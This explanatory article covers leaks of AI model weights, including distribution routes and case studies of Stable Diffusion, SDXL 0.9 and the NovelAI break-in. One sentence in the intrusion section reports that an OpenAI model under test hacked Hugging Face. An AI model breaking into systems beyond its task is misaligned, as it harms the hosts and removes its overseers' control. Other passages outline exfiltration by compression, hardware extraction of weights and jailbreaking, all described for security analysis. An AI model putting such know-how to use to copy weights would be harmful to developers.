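# Leaks of AI model weights through early-access customers and gated research releases

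## What is a weight leak, and how do weights reach people outside a company?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which together determine its output for a given input. A weight leak is the spread of a file containing those numbers to people the model's developer had not authorised to have it. Several well-documented leaks occurred between 2022 and 2024. In August 2022, copies of Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the London company Stability AI and its partners, circulated before the public release. That October, weights from NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-written stories and pictures, appeared online after a break-in. SDXL 0.9, a successor to Stable Diffusion, leaked in 2023, and a language model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024 under the name miqu. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND counted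 at least one case, "arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on Mistral's model and Meta's LLaMA.

### What it takes to run a model

A neural network, the kind of program behind current chatbots and image generators, consists of simple units joined by connections. Its weights are numbers, most of which set the strength of one connection each. Training adjusts them repeatedly using examples, and large models have billions of them. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, so a single project can leave many files from slightly different points in the process.

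To run a model, someone who has its weights also needs the architecture (the plan of layers and connections that the weights fit into), code to carry out the calculation, and hardware with enough memory. These are small obstacles compared with the cost of training. RAND lists only two prerequisites for abusing stolen weights, computing power and the architecture, and adds that an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. It put the computing cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

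The obstacles were even smaller with Stable Diffusion. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* of August 2022, which opened the model to researchers, linked to the code and advertised that the model ran on consumer graphics cards with under 10 GB of memory. The weights were the only thing a person had to apply for in order to run it.

Quantisation lowers the hardware requirement further by storing each weight with fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy. For example, 16 bits allow 65,536 patterns, enough in the usual format to record a weight of 0.3372 to within about 0.0001. Four bits allow only 16. If the weights in one block of the file run from −0.8 to 0.7, those 16 patterns can stand for −0.8, −0.7 and so on up to 0.7. The weight is then stored as 0.3, with the code 1011, an error of about 0.04. Across billions of weights such errors partly cancel out, and the model usually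 gets only somewhat worse.

Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 also shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits (slightly more in practice, because the file must also record the scale of each block). Over a 100-megabit connection, the larger file takes about three hours to download and the smaller about 47 minutes. The smaller file also fits in the memory of two high-end gaming cards. As a result, far more people have a reason to want it and the means to pass it on.

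Model size is one of the defender's few natural advantages, and compression reduces it. RAND reasoned that unauthorised copying is easier to notice or prevent when a frontier model takes up terabytes of storage. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines attacks in which the weights are shrunk first, and suggests defences that include capping outgoing data and making weights harder to compress. A quantised copy also no longer matches the original number for number, so a simple file comparison cannot show that the two are the same model.

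### Why nobody can recall a copy

A copy of a model's weights runs without any contact with the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) concludes that there is no way to recall all existing copies once weights are available for public download. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which the report considers a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot monitor how downloaded weights are used, because there is "no centralized point" from which to do so (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

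If a model that stays on its developer's servers turns out to be hazardous, the developer can patch or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which has over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face. OpenAI cannot reverse that release. These works mostly discuss models that developers published on purpose, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the developer's consent, so it applies equally to leaked weights once they are circulating widely.

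### The routes by which outsiders get a model

A distribution channel is a way for a developer to deliberately give others a model or let them use it. The channels differ mainly in where the weights file ends up.

| Route | Who holds the weights | What the developer can still revoke |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The developer, or a cloud provider that runs the model | Use of the model, for one user or for everyone |
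| Gated release | The host, and every approved applicant who has downloaded them | Further downloads, and permission to use the copy |
| Delivery to a customer's machines | The customer | Permission, updates and support; the decryption key, if the file needs one |
| Sharing with co-developers | Each partner with a working copy | Access to later versions, depending on the partners' agreement |
| Open release | Anyone | Little beyond the developer's own download page |

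With **hosted access**, the user's requests go to machines that run the model, and only outputs come back. Chat applications work this way, as do APIs (application programming interfaces), which let other software send the requests. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the developer can still update safety filters, monitor use, cut off access or shut the system down.

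Outsiders who need to examine a model's internal workings do not necessarily need a copy of its weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box access, where an evaluator sees only outputs (sometimes including the model's written reasoning), from grey-box and white-box access, which expose some or all of the internal workings. A company can provide some of the tools for this deeper access through an interface while keeping the weights on its own systems.

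However, the developer of a hosted model is not always the only one who has its weights. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights of deployed models often stay for long periods on accelerators in third-party data centres, where someone with access to the same hardware could extract them.

In a **gated release**, the developer offers the weights for download, but only to applicants whom it approves or who accept stated terms. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, a guide for organisations that gate several models together, describes a default setting that automatically gives access to any user who agrees to share contact details. The organisation has to switch on manual review if it wants it. It can also reject a user later, at any time, but that only blocks the user from the online repository and doesn't remove a copy already on the user's disk.

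Gated weights get copied even when no one means harm. The cloud provider Exoscale, for instance, needs a customer's Hugging Face credentials to import a gated model, then runs the model from its own stored copy. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, judged gating unreliable as a technical mechanism for downloadable models. Researchers share within their own circles, and the releasing organisation cannot fully monitor whether an approved user passes the weights on. She still thought gating was worthwhile because it creates some barrier.

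**Delivery to a customer's machines.** A company with confidential data may want to run a model on its own hardware. An early-access customer may receive a model's weights before the public does, or without any public release. The miqu leak began with an early-access customer. The contract is the main thing stopping such a customer from sharing the weights.

Hardware can add some protection. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a scheme in which the weights travel encrypted and a chip decrypts them only inside a verified, sealed-off area. In principle, a developer could then withhold the key. But *CloakLM* warns that an attacker who physically probes the hardware or bypasses the chip's firmware can recover readable weights from memory.

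**Sharing with co-developers.** When several organisations build a model together, some of them will need checkpoints long before any outsider does. Stability AI credited Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of a research group at LMU Munich with leading the work on Stable Diffusion, with support from the research communities EleutherAI and LAION, though such credits are poor evidence of who had which files. A partner who helped make the weights may have its own claim to them, so it is awkward to speak of "revoking" its access.

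In an **open release**, the developer lets anyone download the weights, sometimes under a licence that restricts their use. Copying them later is not a leak, because everyone is authorised to hold them, but some uses may still break the licence.

A company can give people access to the same model in more than one way. While researchers were applying to download Stable Diffusion, Stability AI had over 10,000 beta testers making 1.7 million images a day through a hosted version. Of the two groups, only researchers who downloaded the weights had a file they could leak.

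### What does not count as a weight leak

People sometimes describe a model as "leaked" when outsiders have only gained the use of it. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group was using Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, without authorisation. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information from an earlier breach at another company to guess where the model was located. The Next Web reported that Anthropic found no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment. Such misuse of hosted access can go on for some time (the group still had access when the story broke), but the host can end it.

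Tricking a hosted model into ignoring its safeguards belongs in the same category. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that such prompts can make the model behave unsafely for a time but do not give the attacker a fully unconstrained copy.

A leak of source code is also different from a leak of weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a company can isolate weights as discrete files, while its code and know-how are spread across developers' hard drives, documents, messages and memories. Someone who obtains only the training code must still pay for the training, so they are much further from a working model than someone who obtains only the weights.

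Imitation is harder to separate from a leak, partly because people use the terms differently. In distillation, someone asks a hosted model many questions and trains a second model on the answers. The second model may behave much like the first, but its weights are new numbers and no file has left the developer. RAND still includes distillation among its 38 ways of stealing weights, because it counts imitating a model as part of the risk. Including it makes sense for a developer worried about losing an advantage, but is less useful for working out how a particular file got out, since distillation involves no custodian to look for.

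### Intrusion and misuse of a lawful copy

Intrusion is entry into a developer's systems without permission, for example with a stolen password or through an unpatched server, as happened to NovelAI. The miqu leak required no break-in because Mistral had given the model to a customer, and one of the customer's employees passed it on. The two kinds of leak need different remedies, because tighter server security might stop an intruder but can't stop a recipient who already has the file from sharing it.

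Some possible cases fall in between, such as an intruder breaking into the systems of a customer or of a company that hosts gated files. An OpenAI model under test hacked one such host, Hugging Face, in July 2026, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026).

The distinction also affects how to read the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which states that as of December 2025 there were no confirmed, publicly documented instances of "model weight theft". If theft means intrusion, the miqu leak does not contradict this statement, but the NovelAI leak appears to. The statement may cover only the most expensive models, since the surrounding passage discusses closed models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

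### The questions for each case

Placing a leak among these categories requires answers to the same four questions each time:

- **Who held the weights before they spread?** This includes hosts, partners and customers as well as the developer, and it matters which checkpoint each of them had.
- **Under what terms did they hold them?** A research licence, a customer contract and a partnership agreement forbid different things, and an intruder holds the file under no terms at all.
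- **Who put them out?** The person who first posted a file publicly may have received it from someone else, so the uploader and the original source need separate answers.
- **What evidence supports each answer?** It may be a statement by the developer, an admission by the person responsible, a technical comparison of files, or only an inference from timing. The answers within one case can differ in strength: a company may be able to confirm that a file is genuine without knowing who uploaded it.

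## How did Stable Diffusion's weights spread before their public release?

Copies of Stable Diffusion's weights began circulating on the anonymous message board 4chan between about 17 and 19 August 2022. The developers had given approved researchers access about a week earlier, and they released the weights to everyone on 22 August. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. It was most likely an approved researcher, but this is inferred only from who had the files and when, and no admission or technical trace supports it.

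### From the research release to the public one

The research stage opened on 10 August. *Stable Diffusion, generative AI tool, now available in public release* (Kirn, 2022) reported that day that the developers had published the code and admitted academic researchers. Despite the headline, only the code was public. Approved applicants could download the weights from the Hugging Face account of CompVis, the LMU Munich research group that had worked on the model. The change log of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v-1-3-original* (2022), the repository for the newest version that researchers received, begins the same day with two entries that only set up the repository, so applicants can't have downloaded this version from there any earlier.

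*Stable Diffusion*, a short guide from Weights & Biases that predates the public release, described two sign-up forms, one for the beta and one for access "as a research entity". The beta's more than 10,000 testers used a hosted model, so only the research form led to a weights file.

The main checkpoint in CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v-1-3-original* is only 4.27 GB, which a 100-megabit connection can download in under six minutes. A 7.7 GB version, added later, contains both the raw weights and a running average of them, and is mainly useful for further training.

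The public release came twelve days after the research stage opened. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced that the weights were available under an open licence. Open Future's note on the release, *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022), is dated 22 August, as is the licence.

The date of the leak is much less certain. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, dates its *Incident 314* to 17 August and describes the model as "reportedly leaked on 4chan" before its release. The entry's only source is a news article about the model's first week of use, which the journalist must have written after the release. The date also applies to the whole incident, which is mainly about 4chan users making fake pornography of celebrities, so the editors may have been dating the pornography rather than the leak.

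Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three MIT researchers who criticised the release in an essay, wrote only that the weights leaked "a few days earlier" than 22 August. One of them later said in passing, while arguing about something else, that the leak happened five days before 24 August, which would be 19 August.

Neither date comes from a first-hand record such as the timestamp of the original post. Both could be right if someone posted the files on the 17th and most people heard about them on the 19th. The two-day difference matters little for identifying the source, because on either date researchers had already had access for at least a week and the public release was still several days away.

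### The terms of the gate

Before the research stage, the code repository carried the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and share the software. *stable diffusion* (Rombach, 2022), the change that added the new model to the repository, replaced that licence with four sentences. They reserved all rights to the authors, forbade recipients to pass on the weights "directly or indirectly" without the authors' explicit consent, forbade them to distribute harmful content made with the model, and limited the weights to research. The accompanying model card, which describes the model and its training, listed the licence as "Proprietary".

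On the repository's front page, the developers said they were providing checkpoints "only for academic research purposes upon request" to prevent misuse and harm. They called the arrangement an experiment in safe publication and said a more permissive licence would follow. 80 Level's *Developers of Stable Diffusion Release the AI's Code* reported both points and linked to the application form. Its readers were mostly game developers and digital artists, so the restriction and the way to apply were public knowledge well outside academia.

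The licence had few safeguards, though it was meant to restrict access to a file in very high demand. It didn't require recipients to store the weights securely or delete them afterwards. It specified no consequences for breaking its terms beyond those copyright law already provides. It identified the people granting permission only as "the authors". The model card listed Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser as the developers, but not Stability AI, which became important two months later.

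Little is known about how the developers checked applicants. According to Casper and colleagues, people signed up with an email address and gave a justification. In their announcements, the developers didn't give the criteria for approval or the number of people they approved.

Even strict checks could only have kept out someone who invented a university post to get the file, because they couldn't have shown which real academic would share it with a friend.

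Access to the weights was gated for less than two weeks. *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022) replaced the four-sentence licence and the offer of checkpoints on request with a licence that grants everyone a perpetual, irrevocable right to copy, change and distribute the model, including for profit. Anyone who passes the weights on must attach the same eleven restrictions, which prohibit uses ranging from harming minors to giving medical advice. One clause reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but the licensor cannot do this to a copy that runs offline.

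The new licence applied to version 1.4 and to the older checkpoints that researchers already had, which Esser lists as versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. So if someone leaked version 1.3 on 17 August, 4chan readers could download an identical file with permission five days later. The person who leaked it had still broken the terms, but the weights were no longer secret.

After that date, Hugging Face still required visitors to log in and accept the licence before downloading the weights. One such download page, from CompVis, included a notice that visitors could redistribute the weights themselves. By then, the gate served to make people aware of the use restrictions and no longer limited who could have the file.

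### Which checkpoint leaked, and who had it

The accounts that date the leak omit the version number, which could rule out some of the suspects. In its release post, Stability AI recommended version 1.4 and described it as the product of "a few extra training steps" beyond the version 1.3 "made available to researchers". If the file on 4chan was version 1.3 or older, anyone with access could have leaked it. If it was version 1.4, an ordinary approved researcher could not have obtained it through the research release, and suspicion would shift to the developers, their partners and the host.

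Anyone who kept a copy of the original upload could settle this by comparing its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes) with those of the official files for versions 1.3 and 1.4, which are now both public. This works only if the upload was an exact copy of an official file, but people had little reason to compress a 4 GB file before sharing it.

Users who got hold of version 1.3 early had very nearly the final product, version 1.4. Esser's list gives 195,000 training steps for version 1.3 and 225,000 for version 1.4, both starting from version 1.2. The extra 30,000 steps are under 3% of the roughly 1.17 million that version 1.4 had gone through, counting all the earlier stages.

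Four groups could have supplied the file.

**Approved researchers** were probably the largest group with access to the weights, and they were the newest to have it. Group size matters because one person is enough to cause a leak. As an illustration, suppose the developers approved 1,000 people and each independently had a one in 1,000 chance of sharing the file with someone who posted it. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. For a team of 50 people with the same individual odds, it is about 5%. The real numbers and odds are unknown, but if the groups differed in size by anything like this much, each insider would have to be many times more likely to leak than each researcher for the two groups to be equally likely sources. The leak also came about a week after the first researchers could download anything, which is consistent with a researcher being the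 source.

Researchers also had little reason to think that sharing would do harm. In the announcement that opened the research stage, Stability AI promised a public release "soon". It also included a comment from a researcher at LAION, the non-profit behind the training data, which ended "100% open. 100% free." Someone who gave the file to a colleague in mid-August may have felt that they were only giving them access a little early.

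**Staff and co-developers** at Stability AI, Runway and LMU Munich had the files first and are the people most likely to have had version 1.4 before 22 August. However, they had a stake in an orderly launch. They had also held checkpoints before 10 August without any reported leak, but this is weak evidence that they were not the source, because Stability AI had only trained the model over the preceding month.

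**Hosts and technical partners** also had access. By 23 August, seven accounts had made changes to the version 1.3 repository, and at least one belonged to Hugging Face staff. The developers had trained the model on machines rented from Amazon's cloud service, according to Rombach's model card. Stability AI also thanked engineers at CoreWeave, another cloud company, for helping with the public release. Nothing links any of these companies to the leak.

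An intruder could have stolen the weights from any of these places or used a researcher's password to get them. No developer reported a break-in, and anyone whose application was approved could get the weights without one.

The beta testers can be left out, unless some of them had also applied as researchers.

### How the developers responded

Stability AI's release post does not mention the leak. In it, the company describes a few weeks of being "overwhelmed by the response" and working on "a safe and ethical release", and credits Hugging Face's legal, ethics and technology teams. There is no evidence that the leak forced the company to bring the launch forward. Before the leak, the company had already promised to release the model soon, and Casper and colleagues describe 22 August as the planned date.

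The post shows what the developers added while the weights were already circulating. The official software now included a classifier, a second, smaller model that checks each finished picture and blocks those it classifies as explicit. Esser's change also added an invisible watermark to pictures produced by the reference script, so that others could recognise them as machine-made. The watermark does not help trace copies of the weights. People who had only the leaked checkpoint had neither feature. But both are separate from the weights, and users of the official package could switch the classifier off, as the French AI publication ActuIA noted. The leak therefore let people generate pictures without the classifier a few days before the public release allowed them to do so anyway.

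On 23 August, a Hugging Face employee proposed new wording for the gate on the version 1.3 repository (meg, 2022, *Updating gated license details to be a bit more serious*), and a colleague approved it the same day. The proposal came with no explanation. It may have been a reaction to the leak, or equally to the general public having started to click through the notice.

### The quarrel over Stable Diffusion 1.5

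In October 2022, Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its own Hugging Face account, and Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down. In *🚩 Report : Legal issue(s)*, a public thread attached to the model, Hugging Face employee julien-c reported that Stability AI had called the publication a leak of its intellectual property. He marked the repository as disputed while waiting for a formal legal request, and asked both companies to explain themselves, in public if possible. He added that Hugging Face did not know what agreements, if any, the companies had with each other.

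Runway's chief executive replied in the thread that version 1.5 continued research Runway had helped create and publish. He said that Esser of Runway and Rombach of LMU Munich had developed the model, and that it had come out under the open licence. He denied any breach and thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the thread. Stability AI did not explain its side there.

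The paperwork from August gives Runway's position some support. The open licence carries the copyright notice of "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors", and the model card credits the same two people. Stability AI's own announcement had named Esser, with his affiliation to Runway, as one of the two leaders of the work. But Stability AI had provided the computing cluster and was the company the public associated with the model. A contract can give ownership of a model to the company that pays for its training, but payment alone doesn't, and neither company published a contract.

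One commenter in the thread argued more broadly that nobody can steal or leak any model built on Stable Diffusion, because the licence already lets everyone distribute the model and its derivatives. The commenter counted version 1.5 as a "derivative" under the licence because it was made by further training version 1.2, which was openly licensed.

This goes further than the licence does. The licence allows people who make a derivative to set "additional or different license terms" for it, provided that they keep the use restrictions. It doesn't oblige anyone to publish a derivative, so a company can train one, keep it on its own servers and license it to nobody. The right to distribute derivatives comes from the "contributors" to the licensed model, and it is doubtful that this right covers changes a third party has never offered to anyone. No court considered the question, since the complaint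 ended without a ruling and, judging by the thread, within a day or so.

The August leak involved no such dispute among those with authority over the model. They had all agreed that the public should not have Stable Diffusion yet, and the recipients had accepted terms that forbade sharing, but someone anonymously posted it on 4chan. Runway, one of the developers, published the file under its own name with a licence and defended its right to do so. The route was therefore known, and no recipient had broken a promise to the developers.

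Whether version 1.5 was strictly a weight leak depends on whose permission was needed. If Runway could act alone, it was an ordinary release. If a private agreement gave Stability AI a veto, the word "leak" would be easier to justify. The best available evidence that Runway could act alone is that Stability AI withdrew its complaint. This isn't proof, because a company can drop a valid claim to avoid bad publicity, and commenters in the thread were already criticising Stability AI heavily.

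### SDXL 0.9: a second research-only release

In late June 2023, Stability AI tried another research-only stage, similar to the one from the previous August, with a larger model called SDXL 0.9. Researchers could apply for the weights, while the general public could use the model through hosted services, starting with the company's own ClipDrop website. Stability AI planned to collect feedback for a limited period and then publish a finished version 1.0 in mid-July.

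The company had tightened the entry requirements somewhat. Researchers had to log in to Hugging Face with an academic email address and request access to two separate repositories, one for the base model and one for a "refiner" that adds detail to its pictures. Accepting the licence and gaining access seem to have been separate steps. In the discussion thread *can any of the stability team please comment on this?*, a user who could not load the model recalled accepting the terms before gaining access. An academic address shows that someone has a university account, but students have these too, often in very large numbers.

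The legal terms changed more. Stability AI's *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* has eleven sections, while the first Stable Diffusion licence had four sentences. It names Stability AI Ltd. as the party granting permission, which leaves less room for a dispute like the one with Runway. It explicitly covers model weights and forbids recipients to distribute, publish or host them without written consent. Recipients must also cover the company's losses if they break the licence, and agree to have disputes heard in California.

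| | First research licence, August 2022 | Open licence, 22 August 2022 | SDXL 0.9 research licence, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | "The authors" | Rombach, Esser and contributors | Stability AI |
| Passing on the weights | Only with the authors' explicit consent | Allowed, with the use restrictions attached | Only with Stability AI's written consent |
| Commercial use | No | Yes | No |
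| Ending the permission | No clause | Irrevocable | At any time on notice; automatic after a breach |
| Deleting copies afterwards | No clause | Does not arise | No explicit clause |

A second copy of Stability AI's *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* has looser wording. It is undated and attached to what looks like a test page with an unfilled template, and it grants researchers a right to "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" for non-commercial research. Under that version, a researcher who gave the weights to another researcher could have argued that the licence allowed it. The stricter text is probably the later one, since it still contains an instruction to attach the licence to any copies "that you distribute", which makes more sense as a leftover from a looser draft. If so, the company tightened the licence, but it is unclear whether it did this before the first researchers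 got access or only after the leak.

The weights leaked anyway, between the June announcement and the release of version 1.0. The news site Decrypt reported a torrent of about 91 GB and said that a copy someone had posted on Hugging Face had been removed. People downloading a torrent also send pieces of the files to each other, so there is no central copy to delete.

The 91 GB torrent looks like a copy of whole repositories, duplicates included, rather than just the files needed to run the models. Stability AI gave the two models together 6.6 billion parameters, which is about 13 GB at 16 bits per weight and 26 GB at 32 bits. The sample code on the official page specifies a 16-bit "variant", so the repository held the weights in more than one format. An approved researcher could easily have copied everything with the standard download tools, but so could an employee, and nobody has publicly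 established who it was.

Demand was high. On 7 July, a visitor to the official page for SDXL 0.9 opened a thread called *please hurry* (2023) to tell the company to "release it already". The model needed only a gaming graphics card with 8 GB of memory, so many hobbyists could have run it the same day if they had the file. They waited somewhat longer than the company had planned. According to the log of Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-xl-base-1.0* (2023), Rombach added the open version's weights on 26 July.

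The second leak is better evidence about gated releases than the first, because the four-sentence licence or the simple sign-up form could explain what happened in 2022. A year later the company had a proper contract and asked for university addresses, but the weights leaked again. In both releases, outside researchers could all download the same unprotected file, which many more people wanted. Both also came shortly before a promised open release, which probably made sharing feel harmless. Recipients might be more careful with a model that its developer never intended to publish, but these two cases can't show whether that is so.

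Stable Diffusion's open licence of August 2022 covered the same checkpoints that researchers had received, so identical copies of the leaked files were soon legally available. With SDXL, Stability AI instead published version 1.0 as a separate set of weights and kept version 0.9 gated under its research licence. People who had taken version 0.9 from the torrent therefore never gained permission to hold it.

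## What was taken from NovelAI in October 2022, and how?

In early October 2022, someone broke into NovelAI's systems and stole server code and the weights of its new image generator. No customer could have leaked these weights, because NovelAI sold only hosted access. The company soon announced the break-in, but it has not publicly explained how the intruder got in, and nobody has publicly identified the intruder.

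### A company that sold only the use of its models

NovelAI, owned by the Delaware-based company Anlatan, began in June 2021 as a subscription service for writing stories with AI. Subscribers typed into a website, and models on rented machines continued the story. CoreWeave, the cloud company that supplied the machines, said NovelAI reached 40,000 users in its first three months.

NovelAI's image generator opened on 3 October 2022, three days before the break-in, and was unusually good at drawing anime characters. Nieman Lab's *AI-generated art sparks furious backlash from Japan's anime community* (2022) reported that the company had to pause it for emergency maintenance because of "a hacking incident" and a surge in traffic, mostly from Japan and South Korea.

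Anlatan had built the image generator by training Stable Diffusion further and kept the new weights private, as the open licence allowed. NovelAI has published the weights of Genji and Snek, two text models it no longer offers to subscribers, but the image model was brand new and people had to pay to use it.

Within days of the break-in, NovelAI wrote in a technical post that it had itself been given access to Stable Diffusion "for research purposes" before the launch. The post describes three months of discoveries, so the access may have begun around July, before the research stage opened. At least one commercial company outside the group that made the model therefore held its weights before the release, though nothing links NovelAI to the August leak.

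### What made the model worth copying

Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the text prompt. NovelAI kept this method and trained the model on anime pictures. PromptLayer's *nai-anime-v1-full*, a summary of the model, lists Stable Diffusion 1.4 as its starting point.

NovelAI said on Twitter that its training data included pictures from Danbooru, a website whose users label each picture with detailed tags. Training on these pictures and tags taught the model to follow prompts written as lists of tags, such as "purple eyes, 1girl, short hair, green scarf". Danbooru's operators replied that they had no connection with NovelAI and did not condone what it was doing. Many pictures on Danbooru are reposts of work that artists published elsewhere, and some artists were angry that a paid service had used these pictures.

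NovelAI's technical post describes four further changes. The first is to how the model processes a prompt. Stable Diffusion passes the prompt through a text encoder called CLIP, whose layers turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. The image model normally uses the last layer's numbers. But CLIP was originally built to match pictures with captions, and its last layer changes the numbers abruptly to prepare them for being condensed into one short summary of the whole text. NovelAI therefore used the second-to-last layer's numbers, as Google had done with a different encoder in its image generator Imagen.

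One of its test prompts was "Hatsune Miku, Red Dress". Hatsune Miku is a virtual singer with turquoise hair. Early in training, the red of the dress tended to spread to her hair and eyes, especially when NovelAI used the last layer. With the second-to-last layer, the model learned more quickly which colour belonged to what.

The second change deals with the shape of the training pictures. Training is faster if the computer processes many pictures at once, but they must all be the same size, so developers usually crop them to squares. A central square crop of a full-length portrait 1,000 pixels wide and 1,500 tall removes the top and bottom sixths, often including the head and feet. It can also make the tags wrong, since a picture tagged "crown" may no longer contain one.

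NovelAI instead sorted the pictures into "buckets" by shape, as follows:

1. Start with a width of 256 pixels and increase it in steps of 64, up to 1,024.
2. For each width, find the greatest height that is at most 1,024 pixels and keeps the area within 512 × 768 pixels. For example, a width of 512 gives a height of 768, and a width of 384 gives a height of 1,024.
3. Repeat with width and height swapped, remove duplicates and add a 512 × 512 square.
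4. Put each picture into the bucket with the closest ratio of width to height, and discard pictures with extreme shapes that fit none of them.

The 1,000 × 1,500 portrait has the same proportions as the 512 × 768 bucket, so it only has to be shrunk. During training, each batch of pictures came from a single bucket, which the program picked at random. Fuller buckets were more likely to be picked, because otherwise those with fewer pictures would have run out early. Most pictures did not fit their bucket exactly, but trimming them usually removed fewer than 32 pixels.

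NovelAI also raised the maximum prompt length from 75 tokens to 225. Its software splits a long prompt into 75-token pieces, runs each piece through CLIP separately and joins the results.

The last change was an add-on module that NovelAI called a hypernetwork. At several points in the image model, each part of the picture draws information from the prompt. For every token, the model calculates a "key", which affects how strongly each part of the picture responds to that token, and a "value", which is the information it receives. A hypernetwork is a small neural network that adjusts the keys and values without changing the main model's weights. NovelAI found that in some cases this worked as well as or better than training the whole model further, especially when it had few example pictures.

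Anyone who obtained the weights also obtained most of the benefit of this work, but some of the changes require matching software:

| Change | What a person with the weights still needs |
|---|---|
| Training on tagged anime pictures | Nothing |
| Buckets for different picture shapes | Nothing |
| Text guidance from the second-to-last layer | Software that can read that layer (users call the setting "CLIP skip 2") |
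| Longer prompts | Code to split and rejoin prompts of more than 75 tokens |
| Hypernetworks | The module files, and code that applies them |

The missing software was a small obstacle, especially once NovelAI had published its technical post. imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*, a transcript of a session that October with Stability AI's chief executive, includes his explanation for the post. He said that NovelAI had been about to "open-source it" when the theft happened, and he believed the release was planned for the following week. He may have meant the code or just the list of improvements, but probably not the weights, since Anlatan was still trying to stop people from sharing them in November.

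### What came out

The best evidence of what leaked is in complaints that Anlatan sent to other companies. On 30 November, Anlatan (2022) wrote to GitHub about a user who had published part of its server software, known internally as "hydra". It said this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing "our model and development code". Anlatan had to swear under penalty of perjury that the information was accurate, so the complaint is fairly strong evidence that both code and at least one model leaked.

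Two complaints that Anlatan sent to Google, dated 12 November, are more explicit about weights. They object to the distribution of "leaked checkpoint" files for NovelAI through notebooks on Colab, a Google service for running code in a web browser. An anonymous user reposted the text in a Hugging Face thread, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* ("suspected copyright infringement"). Others in the thread called the user a spammer, and one denied that Anlatan had sent any such notice. However, the user gave entry numbers in Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices, so readers could look up the originals. The complaint to GitHub also supports the main point without relying on the thread.

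NovelAI later published its first anime model officially, so anyone who kept a leaked copy can now compare the two.

Neither set of complaints lists the leaked files individually, so it is hard to tell from them whether the hypernetworks leaked too. They probably did, because they belonged to the same image project. The evidence that the text models leaked is weaker. Anlatan's word "model" could refer to one of them, but the complaints to Google concern checkpoints for Colab notebooks, and the one to GitHub concerns a repository with "ImageAI" in its name.

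In its complaints, Anlatan said the GitHub page had direct links to download the leaked software, so at least some of the files were stored elsewhere. The page's name included "4chan" and "lowvram", which suggests that the files had circulated on 4chan, as Stable Diffusion's had in August, and that someone had adapted the software for graphics cards with little memory. Anlatan did not accuse the page's owner of the break-in, and by late November that person could easily have got the code from others who had downloaded the leak.

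### What the company said about the break-in

NovelAI announced the break-in on Twitter. The Japanese news site Gigazine, which dated the announcement to 6 October, reported that someone had hacked Anlatan's GitHub repository and that NovelAI's source code had leaked. The company thus identified one of the places the intruder had reached, but Gigazine did not explain how the intruder got in or mention model weights.

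An anonymous Hugging Face user, stopleakedmodel (2023), gave a slightly fuller account seven months after the leak in *2022年10月6日NovelAIのGitHubとセカンダリリポジトリ不正なアクセスで学習済みモデルが流出*. The post's title states that trained models leaked on 6 October through unauthorised access to NovelAI's GitHub "and secondary repositories". The user probably took that phrase from the company's announcement, but an anonymous campaigner against leaked models is a weak source for anything the company did not say.

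Anlatan probably kept the weights somewhere other than GitHub, because GitHub normally rejects files larger than 100 MB and a checkpoint for a model like Stable Diffusion takes up about 4 GB. If so, the intruder must also have reached that second location, perhaps with a password or access key found in the code, where programmers sometimes leave them by mistake. The intruder could also have stolen an employee's login, or have been an employee. These are guesses, and Anlatan has not confirmed any of them.

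Anlatan told GitHub in a November complaint that the original version of "hydra" was in a private repository, which the accused user had no authority to access. Only accounts that the owner has approved can open a private repository, so the code could not have come from a page that Anlatan had deliberately made public. But this doesn't show whether the person who first took the code broke in from outside or misused an approved account.

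In the same form, Anlatan answered "No" when asked whether it claimed to have technological measures controlling access to the material. The question is meant to identify a separate kind of legal complaint, about people who bypass copy protection. Anlatan was complaining only about copying, so its answer doesn't show that the repository was unprotected.

Other accounts agree that this was a theft, but they may not be independent. Mostaque, who was in contact with NovelAI's engineers, said the code had been "stolen from their system". Nieman Lab's reporter had interviewed NovelAI's community manager. On 2 December, the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp wrote that the method of the hack was still undisclosed and that the leaked code was probably genuine. It dated the leak to 8 October, perhaps because the files took a day or two to spread.

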